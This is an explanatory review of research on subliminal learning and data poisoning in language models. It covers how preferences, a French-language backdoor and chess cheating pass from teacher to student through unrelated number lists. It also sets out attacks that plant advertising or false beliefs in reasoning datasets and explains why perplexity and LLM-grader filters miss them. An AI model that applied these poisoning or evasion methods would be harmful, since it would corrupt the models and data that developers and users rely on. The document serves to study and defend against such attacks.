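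Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Its student, trained only on number lists, answered in French on 23.5% of questions with female names and none with male names. The student had therefore picked up part of the backdoor without seeing the trigger or any French. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. After training only on numbers, its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

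In the backdoor and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's token probabilities. Using probabilities instead of sampled text made a large difference in a test where the teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, while one trained on sampled text explained none. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and do not estimate how often it happens. Transfer can also be very small. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice tests passed to students in seven of eight models, but the shifts ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

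### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, whose rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows in each weight matrix. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues varied the rank and found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and faded at high ranks. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did not transfer the preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank and colleagues also found weaker and less consistent transfer under full fine-tuning, but they took this as a clue to the mechanism.

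Developers who update all of a student's weights would have little to worry about if the effect were only an artifact. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) shows that the inverted U came largely from Nief and colleagues' training settings. They had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank. Low ranks need a larger rate with their version of LoRA, so their low-rank students had hardly moved towards the trait. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased.

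That still left a large gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 LoRA student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. More data closed much of this gap. With 500,000 different lists, LoRA students at every rank and fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference for cats, although fully fine-tuned students needed a million lists to acquire a preference for dogs. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect.

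Restrictions other than LoRA can also help transfer. At 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student never named the cat, but adding a standard penalty on the size of the weight changes raised the rate to 78%. Feng and colleagues think that liking cats is a simple change to the model, and that restrictions on training favour simple changes. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer in the small model Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent, so neither LoRA nor a more elaborate optimiser is necessary.

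So the strong claim in Nief and colleagues' title is wrong, though LoRA does make transfer much easier with small datasets. A developer who uses LoRA on a few thousand examples to save money may be more exposed than one who can afford to change every weight. But large developers can't rely on full fine-tuning for protection, because datasets like DeepSeek's 600,000 traces and OpenThoughts' 1.2 million examples are as large as the sets of lists that were enough to transfer a preference.

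The comparison with production is loose, however. A million lists from a teacher with one strong preference are much more uniform than a real training set, and the students in the MATH experiments were trained with LoRA. Feng and colleagues also report results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, whereas a developer would normally choose the one that best fits unseen data. When the researchers chose it that way, cat and dolphin preferences still passed to low-rank students, but owl and dog preferences barely transferred at any rank. When they repeated the French backdoor experiment, full fine-tuning did not transfer the backdoor at any learning rate they tried.

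### How much does a shared base model matter?

According to later papers, Cloud and colleagues found that number lists passed on traits only when teacher and student came from the same or closely matched base models. Tang and colleagues tested this with models whose pretraining they could compare in detail. They counted a training run as showing transfer if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student shared the same base model, 97% of runs showed transfer, and the median gain among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of pretraining data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred in 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

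These effects are too frequent to be chance, but most are small. Some of the largest cross-model gains also came after training so long that the students' general language ability had suffered. Larger models show the same gap between transfer within a model family and transfer across families. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary language, as experiments on Phantom Transfer suggest.

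On-policy distillation can pass on a trait even when the teacher and student are different models. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 such pairings, and in their matched comparisons a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. The student's text did not mention animals, but the teacher's token probabilities still included animal names. When the researchers trained on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. Much of the trait was therefore in a part of the training signal that a person reading the text would not see.

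They also repeated the number-list experiment with versions of Pythia saved at different stages of pretraining. Early versions learned strong preferences as teachers but passed little on to students from the same stage. Transfer rose sharply in later versions, and the ability to pass on a trait developed separately from the ability to acquire one. One early version affected later students more than it affected a copy of itself, so a teacher that seems harmless to one student may affect another.

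### When the system prompt changes

Students in these experiments often show the trait only when the system prompt matches the one used in training. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when they trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt and 12.9% under an empty prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

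The name in the prompt seems to work as an accidental trigger. When the researchers switched off the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect disappeared. This makes the trait less likely to appear in a product with a different prompt, but also easy to miss in testing. The wording of the test also matters. Feng and colleagues found that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mention the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier post on the same research, a student's probability of saying "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps before the word appeared in any sampled answer.

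### Ten generations of students

Developers often distil models that were themselves distilled, so a trait might pass beyond the first student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists it generated. They trained the next copy on that student's lists, and so on for ten generations. Across three chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students, and then slowly to 21.1% in the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

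The three chains are not a typical sample, because the researchers chose two of the teachers for having output that mostly passed the number filter. Among eight teachers trained in the same way, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, since some kept writing words instead of numbers. In a separate chain whose teacher produced little usable data, the trait disappeared.

With the system prompt removed, the tenth-generation students did not mention owls in any of their 180 answers. But on every test question, their internal activations had shifted in the same direction as those of the owl-loving teachers. When Vo and colleagues added the students' activation shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, also without a system prompt.

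## How can unrelated text carry a trait?

Cloud and colleagues used a short piece of algebra to partly explain how unrelated text can carry a trait. Suppose a teacher starts as an exact copy of the student, and training it on a trait, such as a preference for owls, then changes its weights slightly. The same weights produce its answers about owls and its lists of numbers, so the numbers change slightly too, even though they have nothing to do with owls. The student must change its own weights to imitate those numbers, and the algebra shows that its first step cannot move it away from the teacher.

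Let D be the change in the teacher's weights and J the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights, so that the teacher's outputs change by about JD. A student that takes one small step to match those outputs moves its weights in the direction J′JD, where J′ is the transpose of J. The product of that step with D measures how far the two changes agree:

D · J′JD = |JD|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless JD is zero. If JD is zero, the outputs contain no information about the change, and the student does not move.

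If a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and D = (3, −1), the teacher's output rises by 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1. Ignoring the step size, the student's step is then (1, 2), and its dot product with D is 3 − 2 = 1.

But the teacher's second weight fell by 1, while the student's rose by 2, so a behaviour that depends only on that weight would change in opposite directions in the two models. The algebra guarantees that the two changes agree overall, not that every behaviour does. The guarantee does extend to the trait itself if the teacher acquired it in a single small gradient step. D then points in the direction that reduces the trait's loss fastest, so any small step whose product with D is positive also reduces that loss.

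The argument holds only if the teacher and student share weights. A student with different weights has a different sensitivity, K, and the product becomes KD · JD, which can be negative. The numbers and the trait must also depend on some of the same internal features. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) states this condition in terms of a kernel linking the two kinds of input.

The argument also covers only one training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that nothing in the proof keeps later steps aligned with the teacher's change. A larger change gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of that change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines longer training in small networks that classify handwritten digits and attributes the transfer there to persistent alignment.

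More varied data can correct the errors of a single step. For linear classifiers, *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a student with at least as many examples as weights recovers its teacher exactly. With fewer examples, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that affects its outputs on those examples. In the example above, repeated training on the one output brings the student's weights to (0.2, 0.4). The student then matches the teacher's output, but its second weight has still moved in the wrong direction. Adding an output that depends only on the first weight would lead the student to the teacher's weights, (3, −1).

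### Which tokens carry the signal?

The algebra does not show which parts of a text matter. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that models link certain numbers to certain animals by accident. A model represents tens of thousands of tokens in only a few thousand dimensions, so it cannot keep every token independent of the rest. The researchers call tokens that overlap in this way entangled. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher that favours "owl" will also write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often will become more likely to say "owl".

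Researchers looked for numbers entangled with owls by telling Qwen2.5-7B to love owls and checking which number tokens became more probable. They then told the model to love the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "owl" rose from 1%, making it one of the five most likely answers. With the number 23, "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas training on number lists had worked for seven. In the datasets from the original experiments, an animal's entangled numbers also appeared more often in its own lists than in those for other animals.

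These results show that the associations exist, but not that they cause the transfer. Cloud and colleagues had found that rearranging the numbers within each reply greatly weakened the transfer, even though it left every number's frequency unchanged. Readers of the post also noted that the researchers had not measured whether the internal vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a shortage of dimensions need not force much overlap. Zur and colleagues only partly prevented the transfer when they stopped the teacher from using tokens with a probability below 5%. The success rate of transfer fell from 60% to about 28%.

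Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues made the strongest case against entanglement in a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference. They trained students only on tokens that were not entangled, and the students still acquired the trait. According to Hadley and Gultepe (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, they also found transfer without the shortage of dimensions or the random token sampling that Zur and colleagues' account relies on. The effect therefore does not depend on entangled tokens, though they may contribute to it.

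Schrodi and colleagues instead proposed divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. At most points in a list, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would continue the same way, so the text there does little to distinguish them. At the few points where they would differ, the token chosen is evidence of which teacher wrote the list. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly removed the transfer.

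Divergence tokens are also rare in ordinary prose. *Imprinting*, which compared teachers inclined to accept or avoid harm, found them at about 2% of positions, or roughly 75,000 of the 3.7 million tokens from the harm-accepting teacher. They were mostly function words, the class that includes "the" and "of", for the harm-avoiding teacher, while content words had the highest rate for the harm-accepting one. Among words common in both sets of responses, 941 diverged at significantly different rates for the two teachers. The pattern depended on the context and the teacher and did not follow any obvious safety vocabulary, so a list of suspicious words would miss it.

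### What does the student learn?

Divergence tokens show where the evidence is, but not how a few unusual number choices make a model fond of cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers an explanation based on the model's activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the activations in roughly one direction. This shift makes the model write about cats, which any reader would recognise, but it also has effects peculiar to that model, such as small changes in which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the writing about cats and leaves the changed number choices. The easiest way for a copy of the model to reproduce those choices is to learn the same shift, which also makes it fond of cats.

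Blank and colleagues measured the shift in both models. Let h be a model's activations at the marker that opens its reply, and x a prompt asking for numbers. Averaged over many prompts, the two vectors are

v(teacher) = h(original model, cat instruction, x) − h(original model, neutral instruction, x)

v(student) = h(trained student, neutral instruction, x) − h(original model, neutral instruction, x)

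The student's vector became steadily more aligned with the teacher's during training. For a control student trained on ordinary numbers, alignment stayed near 0.1, where 1 means identical directions.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors cause the effect. When they kept the cat instruction but removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the lists, students no longer acquired the preference. Adding the vector without the instruction was enough to pass the preference on. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour cats without any training, and undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the effect. One direction therefore explains much of what the student learned, though the researchers do not claim it explains everything.

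The tests gave similar results for code and for paraphrased text. They also worked when the teacher's preference for cats came from fine-tuning, although its students named the cat only 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed over 80% of the preference in this case.

This account also predicts which animal preferences will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to the original model and recorded how often the model then named that animal. Those rates correlated at 0.752 with how often trained students named the same animal. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model, and no student acquired those preferences. The peacock vector did affect the original model, but students acquired that preference only when training ran for ten passes instead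 of two.

A student can still learn from its teacher when the teacher's animal preference fails to transfer. In further experiments, the activations of students whose teachers were steered with random vectors showed that they had learned those vectors too, although they had no recognisable trait to display.

### Why the model matters

If the shift affects numbers in ways peculiar to one model, the lists should do little to a different one. Blank and colleagues' results for students trained on number lists agree with this:

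| Teacher | Student | Animal | Named before training | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Cat | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Cat | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |

The researchers also tested whether adding a model's own trait vector made it better at predicting another model's number lists. Qwen's vectors helped Qwen predict its own lists, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. With two versions of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model, each model's vectors helped it predict the other's lists. That pairing is closer to common practice, but the researchers measured only prediction here and did not train students.

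Hadley and Gultepe provide other evidence that the carrier is an accidental feature of the model's weights. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened it if the numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as a cat's nine lives. They tried only one version of this test, on about eight animals, and acknowledge that noise may not drive transfer in unaltered models.

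They disagree with Blank and colleagues on another point. They compared students of teachers given an instruction with students of teachers steered by adding a vector. The students of steered teachers closely matched the vector, even at the layer where it was added. The students of instructed teachers showed no such match, although they acquired comparable preferences.

Part of the conflict may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe took their vector from prompts asking about each animal, while Blank and colleagues measured what the instruction did to a model writing numbers. The two vectors could differ even if both relate to cats. But Hadley and Gultepe also ran a test that does not depend on this choice, in which they froze the student's weights and trained only a vector on the lists. The student picked up the preference from steered teachers but not from instructed ones. An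 instruction may change several layers in ways that a vector added at one layer, as theirs was, cannot imitate. Blank and colleagues' interventions are still good evidence that a vector matters in Qwen, but they do not establish that every student of an instructed teacher learns one.

Nief and colleagues found a more local change. The word "Qwen", which was an accidental trigger in their students, acted mainly through early feed-forward layers. They suggest that the word causes an addition to the activations, which would still be a kind of steering that depends on the prompt.

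Transfer also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Blank and colleagues found that the trait transferred with Adam, which scales down the steps for weights with large gradients, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when both reached a similar training loss. They traced the failure to a small share of LoRA weights whose very large gradients overwhelmed the weak signal along the teacher's vector. When they froze those weights and gave all the others the same step size, the trait transferred again.

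Adaptive optimisers such as Adam seem to make a weak signal easier to learn, without being essential. Plain SGD passed on preferences in Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, so the conclusion that language models need an adaptive optimiser to pass on traits is too strong. Nief and colleagues also reported success with SGD using tuned settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. SGD also works in small image classifiers.

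### Why so much data?

Most demonstrations use 10,000 lists or more, which is odd if the student only has to learn one direction. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. A small dataset might contain too little information about the trait, or it might contain enough information obscured by noise, because each token is only one random draw from the teacher's probabilities.

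The researchers separated these using the set-up of *Subliminal Steering* (2026), in which the teacher's trait is a known vector. The student's weights stayed frozen and it could learn only a vector of its own, which the researchers could compare directly with the teacher's. They trained one student on the sampled tokens and another on the teacher's full probabilities at the same positions. The student trained on probabilities recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists, while the one trained on tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands.

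The two students' first steps were almost identical, and both pointed well away from the teacher's vector, D. Chen and colleagues explain this with a version of the one-step algebra. For a language model, the first step is in the direction FD, where the Fisher matrix F is the average of J′ΛJ over the training tokens and Λ describes the spread of the token probabilities. F stretches the directions that strongly affect the numbers and shrinks the rest. Further training gradually undoes this distortion, which also magnifies any noise in the directions that F had shrunk.

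Suppose a trait has a strength of 1 in each of two directions, but F multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.01. The first training step is then (1, 0.01), which almost misses the trait's second component. To recover that component, training must in effect multiply it by 100. With N sampled tokens, the resulting error in a direction that F multiplies by λ is about 1/√(Nλ). At 100 tokens, the errors are 0.1 and 1, so the noise in the second direction is as large as the trait. At 10,000 tokens, they fall to 0.01 and 0.1.

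Training for longer on a small dataset can therefore make the match worse. With 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps. By step 1,000, it was 2.8 times that of a student that had learned nothing. Each doubling of the number of lists moved the best stopping point later, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps. New replies to the same 500 prompts helped as much as replies to new prompts, which suggests that the student needed new samples rather than a wider range of prompts.

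This agrees with the earlier finding that repeating 10,000 lists does not substitute for having more of them. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* explains the same finding through divergence tokens. A few of these tokens may fit many traits, but all of them together fit only the true one, so each new list narrows the possibilities. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that noise is the main obstacle, since a few hundred lists were enough once they removed it. They have not tested this on students that use LoRA or full fine-tuning. If it holds there, a student trained on a teacher's probabilities could pick up a trait from far less data than one trained on its text.

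### Can ordinary text have the same effect?

In all these experiments, a teacher with the trait wrote the training data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects by selecting examples from existing data. They used preference data, in which each question comes with a better and a worse answer, and removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. A model instructed to show the trait scored the remaining pairs, and students trained on the highest-scoring pairs without seeing the instruction. One student answered in Spanish although its training data contained no Spanish. Others developed a liking for an animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

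Their theory treats instructions and examples as vectors. For an instruction s, a question p and an answer r, it assumes that

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

where φ(s) represents the instruction and ψ(p, r) the example, each with about 10,000 dimensions. The amount by which the instruction raises the answer's log probability is then

log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) ≈ (φ(s) − φ(∅)) · ψ(p, r)

where ∅ means no instruction. If this is positive, the example leans towards the trait, whatever it happens to be about. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the notes of a lecture by one of the paper's authors, describe fine-tuning as moving φ(∅) towards the sum of the examples' vectors. When enough examples lean the same way, the student behaves as though it had received the instruction.

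Each example's leaning toward the trait can be so small that an auditor reading examples one at a time would see almost nothing, but over many examples the leanings add up faster than the random variation does. Suppose the leanings average 0.01, with random variation of about 1 from one example to the next. Over 100 examples, the leanings add up to 1 and the random variation to about 10. Over a million, the leanings add up to 10,000 and the random variation to only about 1,000.

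*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* proves that text from an instructed teacher, even a list of numbers, leans towards the instruction on average, by an amount equal to the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities with and without it. In the paper's experiments, an example's leaning correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of a single update on that example. When the researchers sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each, a group's average leaning correlated much more strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with how far its student moved towards the trait in 200 steps. Averaging over groups raises correlations by itself, so the two ranges are not directly comparable, but the result still supports the idea that weak signals add up.

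Most of these accounts describe different parts of one process. An instruction shifts the teacher's activations, which changes the tokens it chooses at a few positions. Each changed choice tilts the text slightly towards the trait, and these small effects add up during training until the student has acquired something like the original shift. The amount of text needed depends on the noise. The entanglement and divergence-token accounts disagree about which tokens matter, and the evidence favours divergence tokens. Researchers still dispute whether students of instructed teachers learn a single vector.

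The accounts also seem to conflict over transfer between models. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that different models represent examples in similar ways, and their selected data did affect students from other model families. Blank and colleagues' account depends on effects peculiar to one model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) contrasts Aden-Ali and colleagues' result with ordinary subliminal learning. The difference in data may explain the apparent conflict. Answers in ordinary language can lean towards a trait through meanings that many models share, while filtered number lists contain little except one model's quirks.

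The two settings may differ in other ways too. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, transfer from selected pairs grew with LoRA rank, the opposite of the trend for number lists, and its author has no explanation. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on SFT data, because its examples tend to be less varied and already point towards some other behaviour. A set of maths solutions probably fits that description.

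### Random numbers without a teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note published in November, Long and Paulo (2026) went further by using numbers that no language model had written. They took 19,990 prompts asking for more numbers and filled in the replies with uniformly random integers from 0 to 999. After training Llama-3.2-1B on all of them, they estimated how far each number in the replies had pushed the model towards or away from naming a given animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss.

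The original model named the elephant as its favourite animal 17% of the time. When the researchers left out the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, the rate rose to 80%. Leaving out the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants reduced it almost to zero, and leaving out numbers at random made little difference. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but snakes and dragons reached only 6% to 8%, and polar bears barely changed.

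No teacher had a trait to pass on here, so the preference came entirely from which numbers were chosen for training. This fits the combined effect of weak correlations better than the effect of a few decisive tokens. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their effect and left out one tenth at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily across the ranking, from 1% to 50%. The result also gives some renewed support to Zur and colleagues' suggestion that models link numbers to animals, because the order of these numbers was random. However, the estimates apply to each number in its context, so they do not establish that the same number always shifts the preference in the same direction.

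The estimates worked much better when they came from the model that had already trained on the random lists. With estimates from the original model, the elephant rate rose only to 25–28%. The most effective numbers also differed between models, even between base models built by the same recipe but with different random seeds or data order.

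## Can someone plant a behaviour in a reasoning dataset?

Yes, and in one set of experiments it took only ten altered traces. An attacker could tamper with the finished traces in a shared dataset, corrupt the teacher model that writes them, or leave the teacher clean and tamper with the other data used in distillation. Researchers have tested the first approach on real reasoning datasets. Most experiments on the other two use ordinary chat responses or images, so they apply less directly to reasoning data.

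### Ten altered traces in a thousand

For *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari and colleagues altered 1% of the traces in a public dataset and left every question and final answer unchanged. In most experiments, these were ten of the 1,000 traces in s1K, all solutions to organic chemistry problems. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the whole dataset for three passes, then asked it 100 questions of a kind the dataset did not contain. The attacker in this scenario knows which subject to target, but not which model people will train on the data or with what settings.

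| Altered traces | Planted behaviour | Test questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | Recommending a made-up textbook | Chemistry study materials | 79.0% |
| Organic chemistry | A false belief about which molecules are aromatic | Aromaticity | 43.0% |
| Organic chemistry | Recommending a particular VPN, a service that encrypts internet traffic | Online privacy | 69.0% |
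| Organic chemistry | Overstating how anonymous a VPN makes its users | Online privacy | 22.0% |
| Assorted programming tasks | Importing an unverified software library | Web scraping | 98% |

The programming experiment used 200 altered traces out of 20,000 from OpenThoughts. In the chemistry experiments, the original model never showed the planted behaviour, and the student models with the textbook and the aromaticity error never showed it on other subjects. The paper's headline success rate of over 70% holds for the textbook and the software library. False beliefs were much harder to plant, probably because they compete with what the model learned in pretraining.

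The traces that carried the advertisements named the product outright, so this is not subliminal learning. In one example, a sound solution about choosing a reagent compares protecting a reaction with protecting research data online, then returns to the chemistry. A person who read that trace might well find it odd, but s1K has 990 other traces, many of them thousands of tokens long, and larger datasets have hundreds of thousands of traces.

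Training on the tampered datasets also raised benchmark scores, by 10 to 15% according to the paper. The comparison is with the original Qwen model before any training on reasoning traces, not with a model trained on the untouched dataset. In the VPN advertising experiment, scores rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on the maths test MATH-500, from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and from 20.0% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME. The AIME has only 30 questions, so that gain is four more correct answers. In the experiment that planted the false claim about VPNs, the GPQA score rose by only 6.1 points.

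Unaltered s1K would probably have produced most of the gain. When the researchers varied the share of altered traces, the attack success rate rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% with 2% altered, while benchmark scores stayed about the same. The tampering does not seem to improve the model, but it does too little damage to show up in those scores, so a developer still sees the improvement they expected from the dataset's reputation.

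Larger students were more vulnerable. Training on the dataset made the students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters worse on benchmarks than their base models, so a developer might have discarded them anyway. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, benchmark scores and the attack success rate both rose. More passes through the data also raised both, until they levelled off after three or four. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the advertising attack's success rate stayed near 80% regardless of the limit on reasoning length. With the planted false belief, success fell by 12% as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the false belief returned at 4,096 tokens and above.

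Later training removed little of the planted advertising behaviour. Three further passes on clean traces changed the success rate from 81% to 80%, and three passes on a mixture of clean traces and the original dataset left it at 83%. The researchers also tried preference training on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions, though only with the 3-billion-parameter student. After two passes, the success rate fell from 60% to 51%, but the MATH-500 score fell by more, from 63.8% to 51.2%.

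### Can a filter find the altered traces?

Chaudhari and colleagues tried two detectors on 100 altered chemistry traces and 100 clean traces. One used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, on the theory that tampering makes a text read oddly. A threshold that caught 15% of the altered traces also flagged 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than choosing traces at random.

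The other detector was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored each trace from 1 to 10 for consistency, with no information about what the attacker had planted. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught 4% of the altered traces. At a rate of 14%, it caught 41% of the traces with abrupt digressions, but only 18% of those with digressions that blended into the solution. If ten traces in s1K had well-blended digressions, the 14% setting would remove about two of them along with 139 clean traces.

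The grader did better when a chemistry trace strayed into online privacy than when the trace stayed on chemistry. However, the clean traces covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles, so differences between subjects could have affected the scores as much as the tampering did. Google has also released much stronger models since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and we can't infer from this result how well they would do.

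### Why an earlier attack mostly failed

A few months before *Thought-Transfer*, a team with several of the same members found that altering only the reasoning was a poor way to change a model's answers. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) added extra traces to s1K and used LoRA to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the expanded dataset. In each extra trace, the reasoning starts on one problem and drifts to another, for example from the remainder of a factorial to a product of Fibonacci numbers. The final answer is still correct for the original question.

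The student learned to drift in its reasoning but usually did not carry the drift into its final answer. When altered traces made up 17% of the data, its reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 64% of tests, and its final answer was about the wrong problem in 14%. The final-answer rate was 8% and 9% on two sets of coding problems, and the highest rate for any variant was 19%. The researchers also hoped the student would chain several drifts together, which would let an attacker spread the tampering thinly over many traces. However, chains of two appeared in fewer than 10% of tests and chains of three in at most 3%.

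Foerster and colleagues suggest two reasons. Sometimes the student corrects its reasoning, although it openly debated the mismatch in only 17 of 680 traces. More often, it reasons about the wrong problem to the end and then answers the right one as if the reasoning had not happened. The student learned this from the training data, where every altered trace paired wandering reasoning with a correct answer. When the researchers also altered the answers for the last problem in the chain, the student got that problem wrong 84% of the time, while its error rate on the earlier problems stayed at 14%.

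This does much to explain why *Thought-Transfer* succeeded with far fewer alterations. Its target questions were absent from the training data, so no example taught the student to drop the planted behaviour when answering them. A reply can also recommend a product and still answer the question correctly. When Chaudhari and colleagues planted something false, their success rates fell to 43% and 22%, much closer to the earlier results. The two studies also differ in model size and other details, so nobody has isolated the cause. Still, correct answers in a dataset seem to protect somewhat against wrong answers to the same questions, but very little against a habit that appears in answers to other questions.

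This study's benchmark results include a control student trained in the same way on the untouched data, unlike the main comparisons in *Thought-Transfer*. The control scored 43.3% on the AIME, and all nine students trained on altered data scored lower, between 23.3% and 36.6%. Scores on GPQA and a larger maths test barely changed. Tampering may have slightly reduced performance, but with only one control student and 30 AIME questions, the control's higher score may have been luck.

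Filtering worked badly here too. When Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to flag logical inconsistencies, it flagged 43.9% of the clean traces, compared with 63.8% of the altered ones in one of the coding sets. Clean traces are full of false starts, which look a lot like tampering. Each check took about 45 seconds, so checking 114,000 traces one after another would take 59 days, though a developer could run many checks at once.

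### A teacher that advertises

An attacker who corrupts the teacher does not have to edit the student's dataset, because the teacher will write the unwanted content into it. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested this with ordinary responses to instructions rather than reasoning traces. They trained a teacher on a dataset of about 10,000 examples, 50 of which advertised a fictional company. They then trained a smaller student on the teacher's responses to 5,000 prompts from ten different tasks. The table shows how often each model advertised the company on those ten tasks and on tasks that neither model had trained on.

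| Teacher | Student | Ten distilled tasks: teacher, student | Unseen tasks: teacher, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-2B | 69.2%, 73.6% | 5.6%, 33.4% |
| Qwen2-14B | Qwen2-7B | 63.2%, 74.2% | 1.6%, 38.0% |
| Qwen2-14B | Gemma2-2B | 63.2%, 69.4% | 1.6%, 46.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B | 70.8%, 79.4% | 4.4%, 44.8% |

All four students advertised more than their teachers, and on unseen tasks the gap is far too large to be chance. In the main experiment (first row), the student advertised six times as often as its teacher on unseen tasks, but its increase on the distilled tasks was about as large as the variation between training runs. The effect occurs even when teacher and student don't share a base model, as expected when the advertisement is in plain text.

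Advertisements made up 0.5% of the teacher's training examples but about 69% of the student's, or roughly 3,500 of 5,000 responses. This helps explain the amplification, since a model trained on that much advertising is likely to advertise everywhere.

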